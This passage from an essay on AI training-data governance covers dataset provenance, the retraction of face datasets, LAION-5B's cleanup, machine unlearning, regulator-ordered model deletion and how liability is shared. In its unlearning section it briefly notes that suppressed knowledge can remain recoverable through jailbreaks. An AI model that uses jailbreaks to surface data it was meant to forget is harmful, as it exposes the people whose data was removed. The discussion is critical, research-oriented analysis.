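Poor records also cause trouble for the people who build models. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026 for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. One practitioner, who worked on large language models, said the team accepted only data with a permissive licence or an explicit contract. The same person said it was impossible to know which data was legal, and that this could paralyse the work.

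This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how often projects stall. Nine of the 16 interviewees worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, and they worried more about whether their data covered dangerous situations than about privacy law. But some of them also wanted provenance, because engineers need to trace a car's odd behaviour back to the training data that caused it. One interviewee said that "any data without lineage is not trustable".

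The interviews also suggest why records decay. Separate teams managed the sources, the labels and the models, and nobody was responsible for the links between them. Samir's details disappeared in much the same way, because each curator maintained their own table and nobody was responsible for his recording.

### When records expose people or invite lawsuits

A detailed record of where data came from can harm the person it is meant to protect. The laboratory's file on participant 0412 leads to a consent form with Samir's name on it. Giving the precise source of Ruth's post means linking to it. In the worst case, a published list of sources can guide people to illegal material, as LAION-5B's table of links could for anyone who knew what to look for. Amazon's decision to keep no details about the files it scanned could be seen as good privacy practice, though the company did not defend it that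 way.

Curators can avoid most of this by separating what they keep from what they publish. The university and the company could both have used the label "0412" without knowing who it stood for, while only the laboratory held the list linking labels to names. For web pages, a curator could publish the list of sites and keep the exact addresses on its own server, where auditors and investigators could consult them. People should also be able to ask whether a particular page is in the data and get an answer without explaining what the page reveals about them.

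The legal risk is harder to remove, because the records that best show where data came from are also the best evidence against whoever took it. Anthropic's settlement with authors depended on how the company had acquired its books. The lawyers suing Stability AI can cite an open dataset, LAION-5B, while Jane Doe's lawyers have nothing comparable for xAI. A company watching these cases may conclude that it is safer to disclose little and keep few records.

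The risk of lawsuits is a good reason to apply the duty of disclosure to all developers, so that the most open ones are not the only ones who can be sued. Excusing developers from disclosure because of that risk would protect them from people with valid claims. The law would also have to require companies to keep records, not just publish summaries. Otherwise a company that deleted its list of web addresses before training could fill in the European template truthfully and still be unable to tell the police where it had found a picture.

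## Can a dataset be withdrawn once others have copied it?

Even a curator with perfect records can delete files only from their own server. By the time they do, other people may have copied the dataset, built new ones from it or trained models on it. Retraction, the withdrawal of a dataset by its creators, does not by itself remove those copies. The best evidence of what happens after a retraction comes from two collections of pictures of people that their creators withdrew in 2019.

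### Pedestrians, "celebrities" and faces from the news

In 2014, eight cameras filmed people on Duke University's campus. Two years later, the researchers released the footage as DukeMTMC, a dataset for testing software that follows several people from one camera to the next. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), the people in it had not consented, and researchers in the United States, Europe and China could get it freely. In 2019, investigators and the *Financial Times* reported that companies tied to mass surveillance were using it, and the creators took it down. One of them apologised in the student newspaper. The university's review guidelines had called for filming indoors and protecting the data, but the team had filmed outdoors and released the footage openly.

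In 2016, Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset for training facial recognition software. It held about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, according to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025). The researchers called these people celebrities, but many were fairly ordinary. The technology writer Adam Greenfield, who was among them, told the *Financial Times* that the dataset showed "a profound misunderstanding of what privacy is" (quoted in Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*). Microsoft removed it in April 2019, days after the second of two critical investigations, saying "the research challenge is over".

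Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a dataset of faces scraped from Yahoo News articles, was published in 2007 and has never been withdrawn.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced the use of these three datasets in research. They listed the papers that cited each dataset or a derivative (a dataset or model made from it). They then sampled 275 papers for DukeMTMC, 276 for MS-Celeb-1M and 400 for LFW, spread across the years of publication. A few papers appeared in more than one sample, so the total was 946. Because a citation does not prove use, Peng checked which data each paper had relied on.

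The two retracted datasets were still in wide use in 2020:

| How papers from 2020 used the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Through the original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Through a derivative dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Through a model trained on it | 0 | 26 |
| Total uses in the sample | 73 | 54 |

The sample covered a fifth of the papers, so scaling up gives totals of around 365 and 270. These estimates are likely to be too low, because the team could not find every derivative and did not look at use outside published research. Some of the researchers had probably begun their work before the retraction, and others may not have known about it, so the figures do not show that hundreds of researchers knowingly ignored it.

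### How the data got away

MS-Celeb-1M stayed available partly because others had uploaded complete copies to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, and to the Internet Archive. Peng and colleagues found no complete copy of DukeMTMC, but they did find people looking for one, including a student who wrote on Reddit that every paper on their thesis topic used the dataset and asked whether anyone still had it. Researchers find it hard to give up a benchmark because they need to compare their results with earlier ones.

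Most of DukeMTMC's continued use (63 of 73 cases) came through a derivative dataset, DukeMTMC-ReID. Its makers had cropped individual people out of the footage to test re-identification, the task of recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. They could apparently do this automatically, at far less cost than filming and labelling people themselves. DukeMTMC-ReID stayed online when DukeMTMC's creators took down their own website.

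The team examined 41 derivatives of the three datasets and judged that 21 enabled a new application that could raise ethical questions. One, for example, added masks to the faces in LFW to help software recognise people who had covered their faces. Seven derivatives added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". Others only corrected errors or aligned the faces. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a new application is not necessarily harmful, but the people in the pictures had no more say in it than in the original dataset.

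MS-Celeb-1M also spread through models trained on it. The team found 21 GitHub repositories that offered such models, and 20 were still available after the retraction. A developer who downloads one of these models benefits from the 10 million faces without handling the pictures.

The licence was supposed to prevent much of this by allowing only non-commercial research and forbidding users to pass on the dataset or its derivatives. Only three of the 21 collections kept the non-commercial limit, and the other 18 licensed their models for commercial use. Microsoft's licence disappeared along with the dataset's web page, so a newcomer could not easily learn that it had existed.

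It is unclear whether a dataset licence's limits on use apply to models trained on the data. Peng and colleagues collected 14 online posts that asked this about various datasets. One person replied that nearly everyone assumes they do not, "because it would be extremely inconvenient" otherwise. A representative of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, answered that there was no official position. The team rightly calls this evidence anecdotal, but curators can avoid the uncertainty by stating in the licence whether it covers trained models. They should also consider who counts as commercial, because a ban on commercial use, like the one in DukeMTMC's licence, does not rule out use by the police.

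### Use of the retracted datasets since 2021

Later work mostly agrees with the 2021 study. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes research by Luccioni and colleagues, who traced six popular datasets that people kept using after they were withdrawn. *Beyond Real Faces* reports that people often redistribute face datasets that are no longer available from their original sources.

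*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a GitHub search for the names of withdrawn datasets found no machine learning system that used them. This seems to suggest that people stop using datasets after they are withdrawn, but a search for "MS-Celeb-1M" can miss a system trained on MS1MV2, a cleaned version under another name, and companies seldom publish the code of their products.

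Two papers show that MS-Celeb-1M is still in use, though not how widely. *FunFace* (2026), which proposes a way to recognise faces in low-quality images, reports results on data derived from it "to enable fair comparison with prior work". The paper mentions the withdrawal and encourages researchers to use alternatives where they can. *How Private is Private?* (2026) uses MS1MV2 to measure how well software hides people's identities, and states that nobody in its source datasets gave individual consent. Both teams knew about the problem but had a scientific reason to use the data, and the second project may help protect people's privacy. However, every paper that reports a result on the old data gives other researchers a reason to use it too.

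### Would a clearer retraction help?

Neither Duke nor Microsoft asked people to stop using the data when they retracted their datasets in 2019. Duke's website simply disappeared, and Microsoft's explanation suggested that nothing was wrong. The Tiny Images dataset was withdrawn after researchers found offensive labels in it, and its creators handled the withdrawal better by asking the community to stop using the dataset and delete existing copies.

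A retraction notice works best where people look for the data. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) shows one on Papers with Code, a website that listed datasets, warning that Tiny Images "has been retracted and should not be used". Peng and colleagues also want creators to put such notices beside derivatives, and conferences to require authors to check whether their data has been retracted. If the creators have moved on, a government agency or industry group could keep a public list of withdrawn datasets, as *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes for the tests used to compare models. A curator who makes users register before they download, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, can notify those users if the dataset is withdrawn.

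All of this relies on goodwill. A retraction notice would probably have helped the student on Reddit, whose supervisor might then have rejected the dataset. It would do little to stop a surveillance company that already had the footage and publishes nothing.

Some critics of these datasets also worry about withdrawing them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit that found pornography and slurs in an earlier LAION dataset, argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because it leaves the underlying problems unsolved and the largest datasets are already secret. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen point out that people need to be able to study a dataset if systems built on it affect their lives. This is a good argument for keeping one copy on a controlled server for auditors and courts, but it does not justify leaving ten million faces on a file-sharing site.

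A curator can also leave a dataset online and change what users may do with it, but the change may come late, as it did with LFW. When LFW was new, face recognition was too poor for most products, and only 3 of the 38 results on its website from before 2014 came from commercial systems. After 2016, commercial systems produced 41 of 49 results. In 2019, the creators added a disclaimer saying that nobody should use LFW to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for commercial purposes. The disclaimer has no legal force because they had released the dataset without a licence.

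### The withdrawal and return of LAION-5B

LAION handled its retraction much better. It took LAION-5B offline on 19 December 2023, as soon as it heard of Thiel's report on the abuse images. It also took down the derivatives it knew of and urged everyone else with copies to delete or clean them. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (2024) describes how LAION then prepared a new version with help from child protection organisations.

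Those organisations and Thiel supplied more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their web addresses. LAION already had hashes of the images in its dataset, so it could compare the two lists without opening any links. It removed 2,236 matches. As a precaution, it also removed other entries that its safety classifier rated as very probably unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words. In total, it removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset.

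The second step also gave people who held the old version a safe way to clean it. They could compare their table with the new one and delete every entry missing from the new one. If LAION had published a list of the 2,236 links, it would have created a directory of abuse images. The links are much harder to pick out among tens of millions of mostly harmless entries.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands of such links. The figure is an upper bound only for the images LAION's partners knew about in July 2024, and LAION's image comparison would have missed resized copies of even those. The new version is safer than the old one, but nobody can certify that it contains no such links.

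Old copies are a bigger problem, because LAION cannot tell who has them or whether anyone followed its advice. The original datasheet in *LAION-5B* said that a picture deleted from the website hosting it would be "automatically removed" from the dataset, but this could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

Models trained on the old version also remain. Thiel's report recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them "where feasible". The company Runway later removed one of these models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal made the model harder to find but did not disable copies on other people's computers.

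### Could anyone recall CommonPool?

CommonPool, which contains Anna's wedding picture in the earlier example, would be even harder to withdraw. Hong and colleagues report that the DataComp datasets were downloaded 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. The paper that introduced the datasets had only about 400 citations at the time. Many downloads are presumably repeats or automated, but a citation study like Peng's would still miss most of the users.

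Some of CommonPool's users are companies. Hong and colleagues found messages on the project's GitHub page from people who said they were downloading the data for their employer, but did not learn whether it was for research or for a product. The curators warn against using the pool in deployed software, but this warning does not bind the companies, because the Creative Commons licence on the table of links and captions allows commercial use. The curators cannot revoke that licence for anyone who follows its terms, so a company could keep its copy of the table and pass it on even if the curators took CommonPool down.

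The licence does not cover the pictures or Anna's privacy, so she may have a claim against the company even if the curators do not. She would first have to find out that the company has her picture.

### Why deleting a record leaves its influence behind

Suppose a company uses a straight line to predict salaries from years of experience. Three employees with one, two and three years earn £22,000, £24,000 and £26,000. A fourth, with four years, earns £36,000. The line that best fits all four rises by £4,400 a year and predicts £33,600 for the fourth employee. If she asks for her data to be deleted and the company deletes only her row in the table, the line still predicts £33,600 for her.

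The company can remove her influence by fitting a new line to the other three salaries, which rises by only £2,000 a year and predicts £28,000 for her. But if she had earned £28,000, the new line would be identical to the old one and would still predict her salary exactly, because it can be worked out from her colleagues' salaries. One practitioner whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed used a similar example, and worried that a court might ask why a system can still predict information that its owner has deleted.

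A language model has billions of parameters instead of two, and training on each record changed many of them slightly, so the developer cannot look up where Ruth's post is stored and erase it. As with the salaries, the surest way to remove the post's influence is to train the model again without it.

Retraining a large model can cost many millions of pounds, so nobody does it to remove one post. Researchers have looked for cheaper ways to get the same result. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into parts, training a separate small model on each, and combining their answers. If someone withdraws their data, the developer retrains only the model trained on the part that contained it. This guarantees removal, but many small models usually perform worse than one large one.

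Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, suggest saving the model frequently during training. If a source later turns out to be unlawful, the developer returns to the last version saved before that source was used and resumes training without it. This saves a lot of work if the source was added near the end. But developers usually shuffle web pages thoroughly, so pages from Ruth's forum may have been used from the first day. The method also requires records of when each source was used, which many developers do not keep.

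### Machine unlearning, and how well it works

Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model. Exact methods retrain the model without those records, while approximate methods adjust the finished model. A simple approximate method runs training in reverse on the text to be forgotten, so that the model predicts it worse, while continuing ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation that retraining would.

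A model adjusted to forget part of its training data should be almost indistinguishable from one trained only on the rest. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for meeting this standard. Many of the field's tests check only whether a model declines to answer questions about the data it was meant to forget, but a model can learn to decline those questions while the data still affects its other answers.

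Current unlearning methods do poorly under stricter tests. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that a method can appear to succeed by suppressing an answer while leaving the underlying knowledge recoverable by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. The study also describes how tests can miss the opposite failure, removing too much. In one popular benchmark, developers remove dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then check for damage with a broad exam that has few questions on either subject, so a method could ruin the model's grasp of ordinary microbiology and still score well.

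*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) tested several widely used unlearning methods on image and language models and found that most did not remove all of a record's influence when the training data also contained similar records. Scraped data would often contain similar records about the same person. A wedding photographer may have put twenty pictures of Anna online, and members of Ruth's forum may have quoted her post in their replies. The request itself is part of the problem, because even a model retrained without Ruth's post would learn about Owen from the quotations. A developer who wants the model to forget him has to find those as well.

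A model that has been made to forget an image may also still recognise a slightly altered copy, even though a model retrained without the image would not. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) calls this residual knowledge and proposes a way to reduce it. Its tests used small image classifiers, so they provide little evidence of how the method would work in a large commercial model.

Approximate unlearning may still be worth using, because people are better off if a chatbot becomes much less likely to repeat their home address. But a developer who has used it should not tell people that their data no longer influences the model, because nobody can yet show that for a large model without retraining it. The practitioner who gave the salary-like example wanted "provable unlearning processes" for this reason.

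### When regulators order a model deleted

Deleting the whole model avoids these doubts, and regulators have sometimes required it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did so in 2019, according to the law firm Mintz (2024), when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms derived even partly from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users. In 2021, the FTC gave the photo storage app Everalbum 90 days to destroy the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a commissioner who called this "an important course correction", because the FTC had earlier let companies keep technology that got much of its value from "ill-gotten data".

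South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, also ordered a model destroyed in January 2025. The payment company Kakao Pay had passed the details of about 40 million users to Alipay, which used them to score how likely each customer was to have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. The regulator ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model and fined Kakao Pay. Kakao Pay sued to overturn the sanctions against it, and a court in Seoul ruled against the company in June 2026, Edaily reports.

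European regulators can also order a company to erase a model. The possible measures range from a fine to deleting the whole dataset or the model itself, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's (2024) summary of an opinion by the European Data Protection Board. The measure has to be proportionate, which depends partly on whether the company could retrain the model instead.

The FTC has become more reluctant to order deletion. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other details, although its privacy policy did not allow this. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC alleged that OkCupid placed no restrictions on how Clarifai could use the data and later tried to conceal what it had done. The March 2026 settlement forbids OkCupid and its affiliate from misrepresenting their privacy practices,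 but orders no payment or deletion. According to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, one commissioner described deletion orders as "the more extreme measures" on the day the FTC announced the settlement.

Clarifai deleted the photos even though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. In April it certified the deletion to the FTC and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It did not answer questions about how many models there had been or how long they had been in use. The deletion came 12 years late for the people in the photos, and any customer who had used the models in the meantime had already benefited.

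All four cases involved models built for a narrow purpose, such as recognising faces or scoring customers. A regulator would find it much harder to justify destroying a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users on the grounds that some of its training data was unlawful. Larger and more popular models might therefore be safer from deletion, even though more people's data went into them.

### Can a later fix cure unlawful collection?

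Utsunomiya and colleagues think developers expect too much from repairs. They assume, for the sake of argument, that unlearning works perfectly, so that a model answers every question just as a retrained one would. They argue that the developer would still be liable for unlawfully copying the data, because that act was complete as soon as the copy was made. Unlearning might reduce the penalty, as returning stolen property can for a thief.

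They add that the developer keeps its head start even after it deletes the files. Unlawful data may have helped it bring a product to market sooner, and it keeps the customers it won that way. If the worst penalty is an order to delete, a company may find it cheaper to take the data and wait to be caught. They therefore want courts to be able to take away the profits and, in some cases, the model.

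Utsunomiya and colleagues overstate current law. They assume that training on copyrighted work without permission is infringement, which courts have not settled. In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup allowed the training but objected to the pirated copies. They also claim that a model's parameters amount to a copy of the works it learned from. That may be right for a novel the model can reproduce verbatim, but models cannot store most of their training text that way.

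The moral argument does not depend on either claim. If a curator wronged Owen by copying his sister's post about his drinking, nothing the curator does later changes that. Owen can fairly object if a company answers his complaint by announcing a new filter, as though that settled the matter.

Defenders of later fixes can accept this and reply that a repair still helps Owen if it makes a model less likely to reveal his relapse to an employer, even if it doesn't undo past harm. If the law gave no credit for repairs, a developer that discovered a problem would have less reason to fix it and more reason to hide it. Utsunomiya and colleagues allow that later measures can reduce the damages a developer owes, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much credit a repair deserves. That should depend on what the developer can demonstrate. A developer that retrains without the forum and deletes its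 copy has removed the source of the risk. Blocking questions that contain Owen's name does much less, because someone can ask about a teacher in his town instead.

Repairs count for more when the original collection was legitimate. If Samir agreed to be recorded and later withdraws his consent, the laboratory did nothing wrong by recording him. It can honour his decision almost completely by deleting his recordings and retraining its own model without them. But it can't retrain the models that other people trained on his voice while the dataset was public.

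## Who should bear the risks when a dataset is reused?

In September 2022, a Californian artist known as Lapine uploaded a recent picture of herself to Have I Been Trained?, a website for searching LAION-5B. The results included two photographs of her face that her surgeon had taken in 2013, before and after a set of procedures. Lapine, who has a rare genetic condition, had signed a form that allowed only private use of the photographs by her doctor. She suspects that someone took them from his files after he died in 2018, but nobody knows who put them online.

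Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) confirmed from the records of the artist, Lapine, that the LAION dataset linked to medical pictures of her. It also found links to thousands of similar patient photographs. When a friend of Lapine's asked the LAION team how to get her pictures out of the dataset, an engineer replied that the best way was to ask the website hosting them to take them down, because LAION held only links. Lapine objected that a leaked photograph was now "part of a product" and that she had no way to remove it. Her name was not attached to the pictures, and nobody has shown that an image generator reproduced her face.

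LAION still gives much the same answer. On its website's *Questions, answered* page, it explains that the datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so there is "nothing to remove" when someone wants the picture itself taken out. It does offer to delete an entry under European privacy law, though, if the picture shows the person asking and LAION can verify the request. In 2022, the offer covered only European citizens, and only if the picture came with a name, so Lapine would have met neither condition.

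The advice to contact the host is sensible but incomplete, because LAION did more than pass on addresses. It downloaded the pictures, scored how well each one matched its caption, discarded the pictures and published the links. It can also delete links, as it later did for the abuse images and the photographs of Brazilian children. LAION therefore cannot dismiss a complaint just because it doesn't host the pictures.

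### Five grounds for assigning responsibility

People can be responsible for a risk because they caused it, could foresee it, could prevent it most cheaply, gain from whatever creates it, or agreed to bear it. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made cheap prevention central to the theory of accident law. He argued that society will spend the least on accidents and precautions combined if the law puts the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

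Applied to Lapine's photographs, the five grounds give these answers:

| Party | Caused the risk? | Could foresee it? | Could prevent it cheaply? | Gained? | Agreed to bear it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject (Lapine) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Uploader (unknown) | Yes, by exposing the pictures | Exposure, but probably not AI training | Yes, by leaving them in the file | Unknown | Unknown |
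| Curator (LAION) | Yes, by listing them | Yes | Yes, before release | Reputation, but little money | Partly, by choosing to publish |
| Distributor (Hugging Face) | Partly, by spreading the list | Yes, once someone complained | Yes, by taking the list down | Traffic and customers | Partly, by choosing to host it |
| Model developer | Partly, by training on them | Yes, after reading the curators' warnings | Only for its own model | Most of the money | Yes, by ignoring the warnings |
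| Model user | Barely | No | No | A little | No |

Lapine has borne the risk, although none of the grounds supports this, and they differ on who should have borne it instead. Based on causation, responsibility falls first on whoever uploaded the pictures. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* takes this view, arguing that the pictures should never have been online and would then not have reached LAION. That is true, but nobody can find the uploader, so blaming only that person leaves Lapine bearing the risk.

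If the risks should fall on whoever could foresee the harm, the curator and the developer should bear them, because someone who leaked a medical file around 2018 had little reason to expect image generators. If they should fall on whoever gains from the reuse, the developer should bear most of them. Who could prevent the harm most easily depends on timing. While LAION had the pictures on its own computers, it could have run one more filter over them and benefited every later user, whereas 1,000 developers each building that filter would repeat the same work 1,000 times. After release, the curator could no longer reach other people's copies, and only a developer could keep the pictures out of its model.

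The answers would change if Lapine had posted a holiday portrait of herself last year, because she would have helped cause the exposure and could have foreseen that someone might scrape the photo. But a general rule that puts the risk on the data subject would also put it on people like Lapine, who did nothing to cause their exposure.

### Should curators answer for foreseeable reuse?

Hong and colleagues argue that dealing with a widely used dataset may be more effective than dealing with each model trained on it, which they call tackling the "root" rather than the "leaves". If LAION removes a link, nobody who downloads the dataset later will get the picture through it. If LAION refuses, Lapine has to write to every developer who has downloaded the dataset, and most of them have never publicly said they did.

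Curators can usually foresee this reuse. The LAION-5B paper acknowledged that the dataset contained personal information and advised against deploying models trained on it without careful study. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen were nevertheless trained on parts of it. CommonPool's curators released their dataset in April 2023, when they could already see how LAION-5B had been used. Peng and colleagues add that commercial use is partly a sign that a research dataset has succeeded, so its creators can expect it.

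Curators carry less of the blame when developers have read a warning and made their own choice, but they still carry some. Similarly, a chemist who leaves a bottle of poison on a park bench is not a poisoner, but leaving it there is unacceptable even with a warning label.

The more troubling objection is that such a rule punishes openness. Lapine found her pictures only because LAION had published its list. When Ars Technica asked Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, about her case, he contrasted LAION's openness with GPT-3, whose training data nobody outside OpenAI could inspect. LAION likewise argues that open datasets let anyone examine and correct them. Hong and colleagues point out that the rule could also discourage curators from protecting privacy, because if they try and fall short, regulators could treat the attempt as proof that they knew of the risk. Curators might then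 be safest if they neither filtered their data nor published it.

This objection is about who gets caught, and requiring every developer to disclose its sources would largely answer it. A company that assembles its own secret training set is also a curator, and it owes the same care to the people whose data it uses.

*Unsettled Law* (2024) raises the idea of a safe harbour, which would protect an organisation from most claims if it had followed customary and best practices for preventing foreseeable harm. This could reverse the perverse incentive, because a curator who filtered carefully and removed entries on request would be safer than one who did neither. The word "customary" is a weak point, because customary practice in this field has been poor. A curator could have followed it in 2022 and still left thousands of patient photographs in a dataset. The protection should therefore depend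 on stated measures, and it should end when a curator refuses a well-founded request like Lapine's.

A duty on curators is also of limited use if they cannot pay damages. LAION, for example, is a nonprofit organisation and might be unable to pay Lapine even if she won a case against it.

### Should developers answer because they choose the use?

Developers usually have more money than curators, and they make the choices that turn a list of links into a product. LAION, for example, did not decide to sell an image generator. A curator also cannot protect everyone a model affects. Hong and colleagues use the term "model subject" for a person about whom a model makes decisions, such as a job applicant whose application it screens. That person may not be in the dataset, so even the most careful curation would not be enough to protect them. The company that builds or uses the screening tool has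 to do that.

Ciston (2025) advises people who adopt a dataset to look for consent problems and ethical concerns beyond those its creators listed, because new ones may have emerged since or may arise from the new use. American privacy law is easier to apply to developers than to academic curators. California's act, for example, covers only businesses. Hong and colleagues want to address the problem at its source, but they also recommend that state attorneys general take action against prominent companies that use CommonPool.

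If only curators answered for a dataset, companies could let others take the risk for them. In a passage reproduced in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022), the writer Andy Baio argues that corporations avoid accountability by outsourcing data collection to non-commercial bodies. *Unsettled Law* describes a hypothetical case in which company X is not allowed to copy certain data but organisation Y is, perhaps because it does academic research. Y publishes the data, and X downloads it. The case looks worse if X paid for Y's work knowing that Y would probably publish the data, and worse still if the two were partners.

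The middle version resembles LAION-5B, which Stability AI helped to sponsor. Sponsorship does not prove that the company wanted to escape liability, since it may also have wanted to support open research. But a company that pays for a dataset and then builds a product on it has some responsibility for what the dataset contains.

Developers can fairly object that they often cannot tell which licence terms apply to what they receive. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence. Permissive licences remained in place from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but each kind of licence that imposes obligations did so in less than 7%. A developer at the end of such a chain may see no sign that the dataset's original curator restricted its use.

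Lapine called her case "the digital equivalent of receiving stolen property", and the comparison suggests a fair answer. In many legal systems, someone who innocently buys a stolen bicycle commits no crime but still has to give it back. A developer who unknowingly trained on her pictures would deserve no punishment, but would have to delete its copies once it learned the facts and do what it could about the model. A developer that uses a dataset without a licence has less excuse, like a buyer who asks no questions about a bicycle without papers. The remedy cannot be the same, however, because a developer cannot give back a picture's influence on a model.

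### When research data ends up in commercial products

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows how easily research data becomes part of commercial products. Its terms allow only non-commercial research and education, but Peng and colleagues found nine GitHub repositories that offered ImageNet-trained models under commercial licences. Popular toolkits such as Keras and PyTorch also include such models. As with MS-Celeb-1M, a company can benefit from the photographs by downloading a trained model. Peng and colleagues quote an online comment that this is not easy to prove.

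The people in the pictures have reason to object even though the pictures are the same. Some would gladly help science but not a company. Lawmakers also give researchers special permissions because the public is supposed to benefit from their work. LAION, for instance, relies on an exception in European copyright law that lets research organisations copy works for data mining even if the owner has opted out. A company that downloads the same pictures through LAION's links cannot use that exception and has to respect opt-outs, but it still gets a list of links that the exception helped LAION compile.

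The benefits and burdens are therefore badly matched. Lapine bore a risk that LAION justified by its research, and companies earned money from the result. Defenders of commercial reuse can argue that most research reaches the public through products, and that small firms need open datasets because they cannot afford to build their own. Those are good reasons not to ban commercial reuse, but a fairer rule would require a company that puts research data into a product to meet every condition it would have faced if it had collected the data itself. Before training on LAION-5B, a company would have needed its own legal basis for using pictures of Europeans, and it would have had to look for medical photographs. The company earning the income would then pay for meeting these conditions once research no longer justified the use.

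### Sharing responsibility without losing it

Peng and colleagues want many parties to share responsibility, including those who are not to blame for a harm but may be well placed to prevent it. For example, the committees that choose papers for conferences did not create ImageNet, but they can require authors to name their datasets, justify the choice and certify that they followed each dataset's terms.

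Peng and colleagues give each of the other parties duties too. Dataset creators should write specific licences, watch for misuse after release, and review each request for access if the data is especially risky. They should also require permission for derivatives, except for kinds approved in advance. Users should obey a dataset's terms and judge whether it suits their purpose. Other researchers should study how people use datasets without waiting for a scandal. Peng and colleagues concede that this adds to the work of dataset creators, who told them that the field already undervalues that work.

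Shared duties are easily left undone, as Lapine discovered. A LAION engineer referred her friend to the hosting website. When the friend asked about Stability AI's copy, the engineer suggested compiling a list of unwanted links that developers could choose whether to avoid. Mostaque said he could not speak for LAION and offered no plan for requests like hers. Ars Technica called this a game of "pass the buck". Distributors can also be slow to respond. In *Legal Issue*, a complaint posted on Hugging Face, one user alleged that the company had left a report about another LAION dataset unanswered for seven months.

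In this plan, Peng and colleagues also assume that people mean well, and they explicitly leave aside malicious users and harm outside research. Even a conscientious committee would struggle, because authors cite datasets poorly. Only six of the 60 papers the team checked gave a web address or similar details for finding the data, and the team could not identify the dataset in 42 of 446 citations.

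Shared responsibility works better if each party has a specific task. In Lapine's case, LAION should have deleted the links and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face should then have updated the table and alerted registered users, and developers should have deleted their copies. Whoever received her complaint first should have passed it on, so that she had to ask only once.

Courts can already let an injured person claim full compensation from any one of several responsible parties, who then divide the bill among themselves. The GDPR applies this rule to organisations involved in the same processing of personal data, though it is less clear that a curator and a later developer fall into that group. The rule can be hard on a party that played a small part but has money. But the parties can find out who did what much more easily than Lapine can, and she would not have to wait while they argued.

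### Communities that decide in advance

Some communities try to prevent these disputes by deciding together, before anyone takes their data, who may use it. The CARE principles, which an alliance of Indigenous data experts published in 2019, call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics in the use of data about Indigenous peoples. They address a gap in individual consent. A singer may agree to be recorded performing a ceremonial song, but the song can belong to a whole people, who may hold that only some of them should hear it.

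Traditional knowledge labels, developed by the organisation Local Contexts, put such rules into a record's metadata. A label might state that a song is meant for one season or that outsiders may not sell it. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes these labels as putting collective consent before individual consent. But a label helps only if later curators keep it and developers obey it, and many of them lose even ordinary licences.

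Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, relies on controlling access to its recordings. In 2018, it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days, and used it to build speech recognition for the language. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings and has refused to hand them to large technology companies. Its licence requires that the benefits return to Māori. This control does not extend to other recordings of the language. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, on data that included more than 1,000 hours of audio labelled as Māori, which it had collected from the web.

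### The choirs that shared a dataset

In a data trust, an intermediary has the authority to decide how others may use the data, according to the ODI, a British institute that studies data policy. Serpentine, a public art institution in London, tested the idea with 15 community choirs from across the UK. The choirs recorded a songbook by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, who worked with outside engineers to train AI models for an exhibition that opened in autumn 2024. The dataset contains 483 recordings, according to Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Data Card*.

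In *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024) describe legal arrangements they designed with lawyers. A Serpentine company acts as intermediary, licensing the recordings and enforcing the terms. One agreement pools the singers' rights in their performances and sets rules for permitted uses, security, credit and payment. Another lets solo singers, whose voices can identify them, authorise the company to exercise their privacy rights for them. Unlike Lapine, a singer would have someone to contact if a developer misused a recording.

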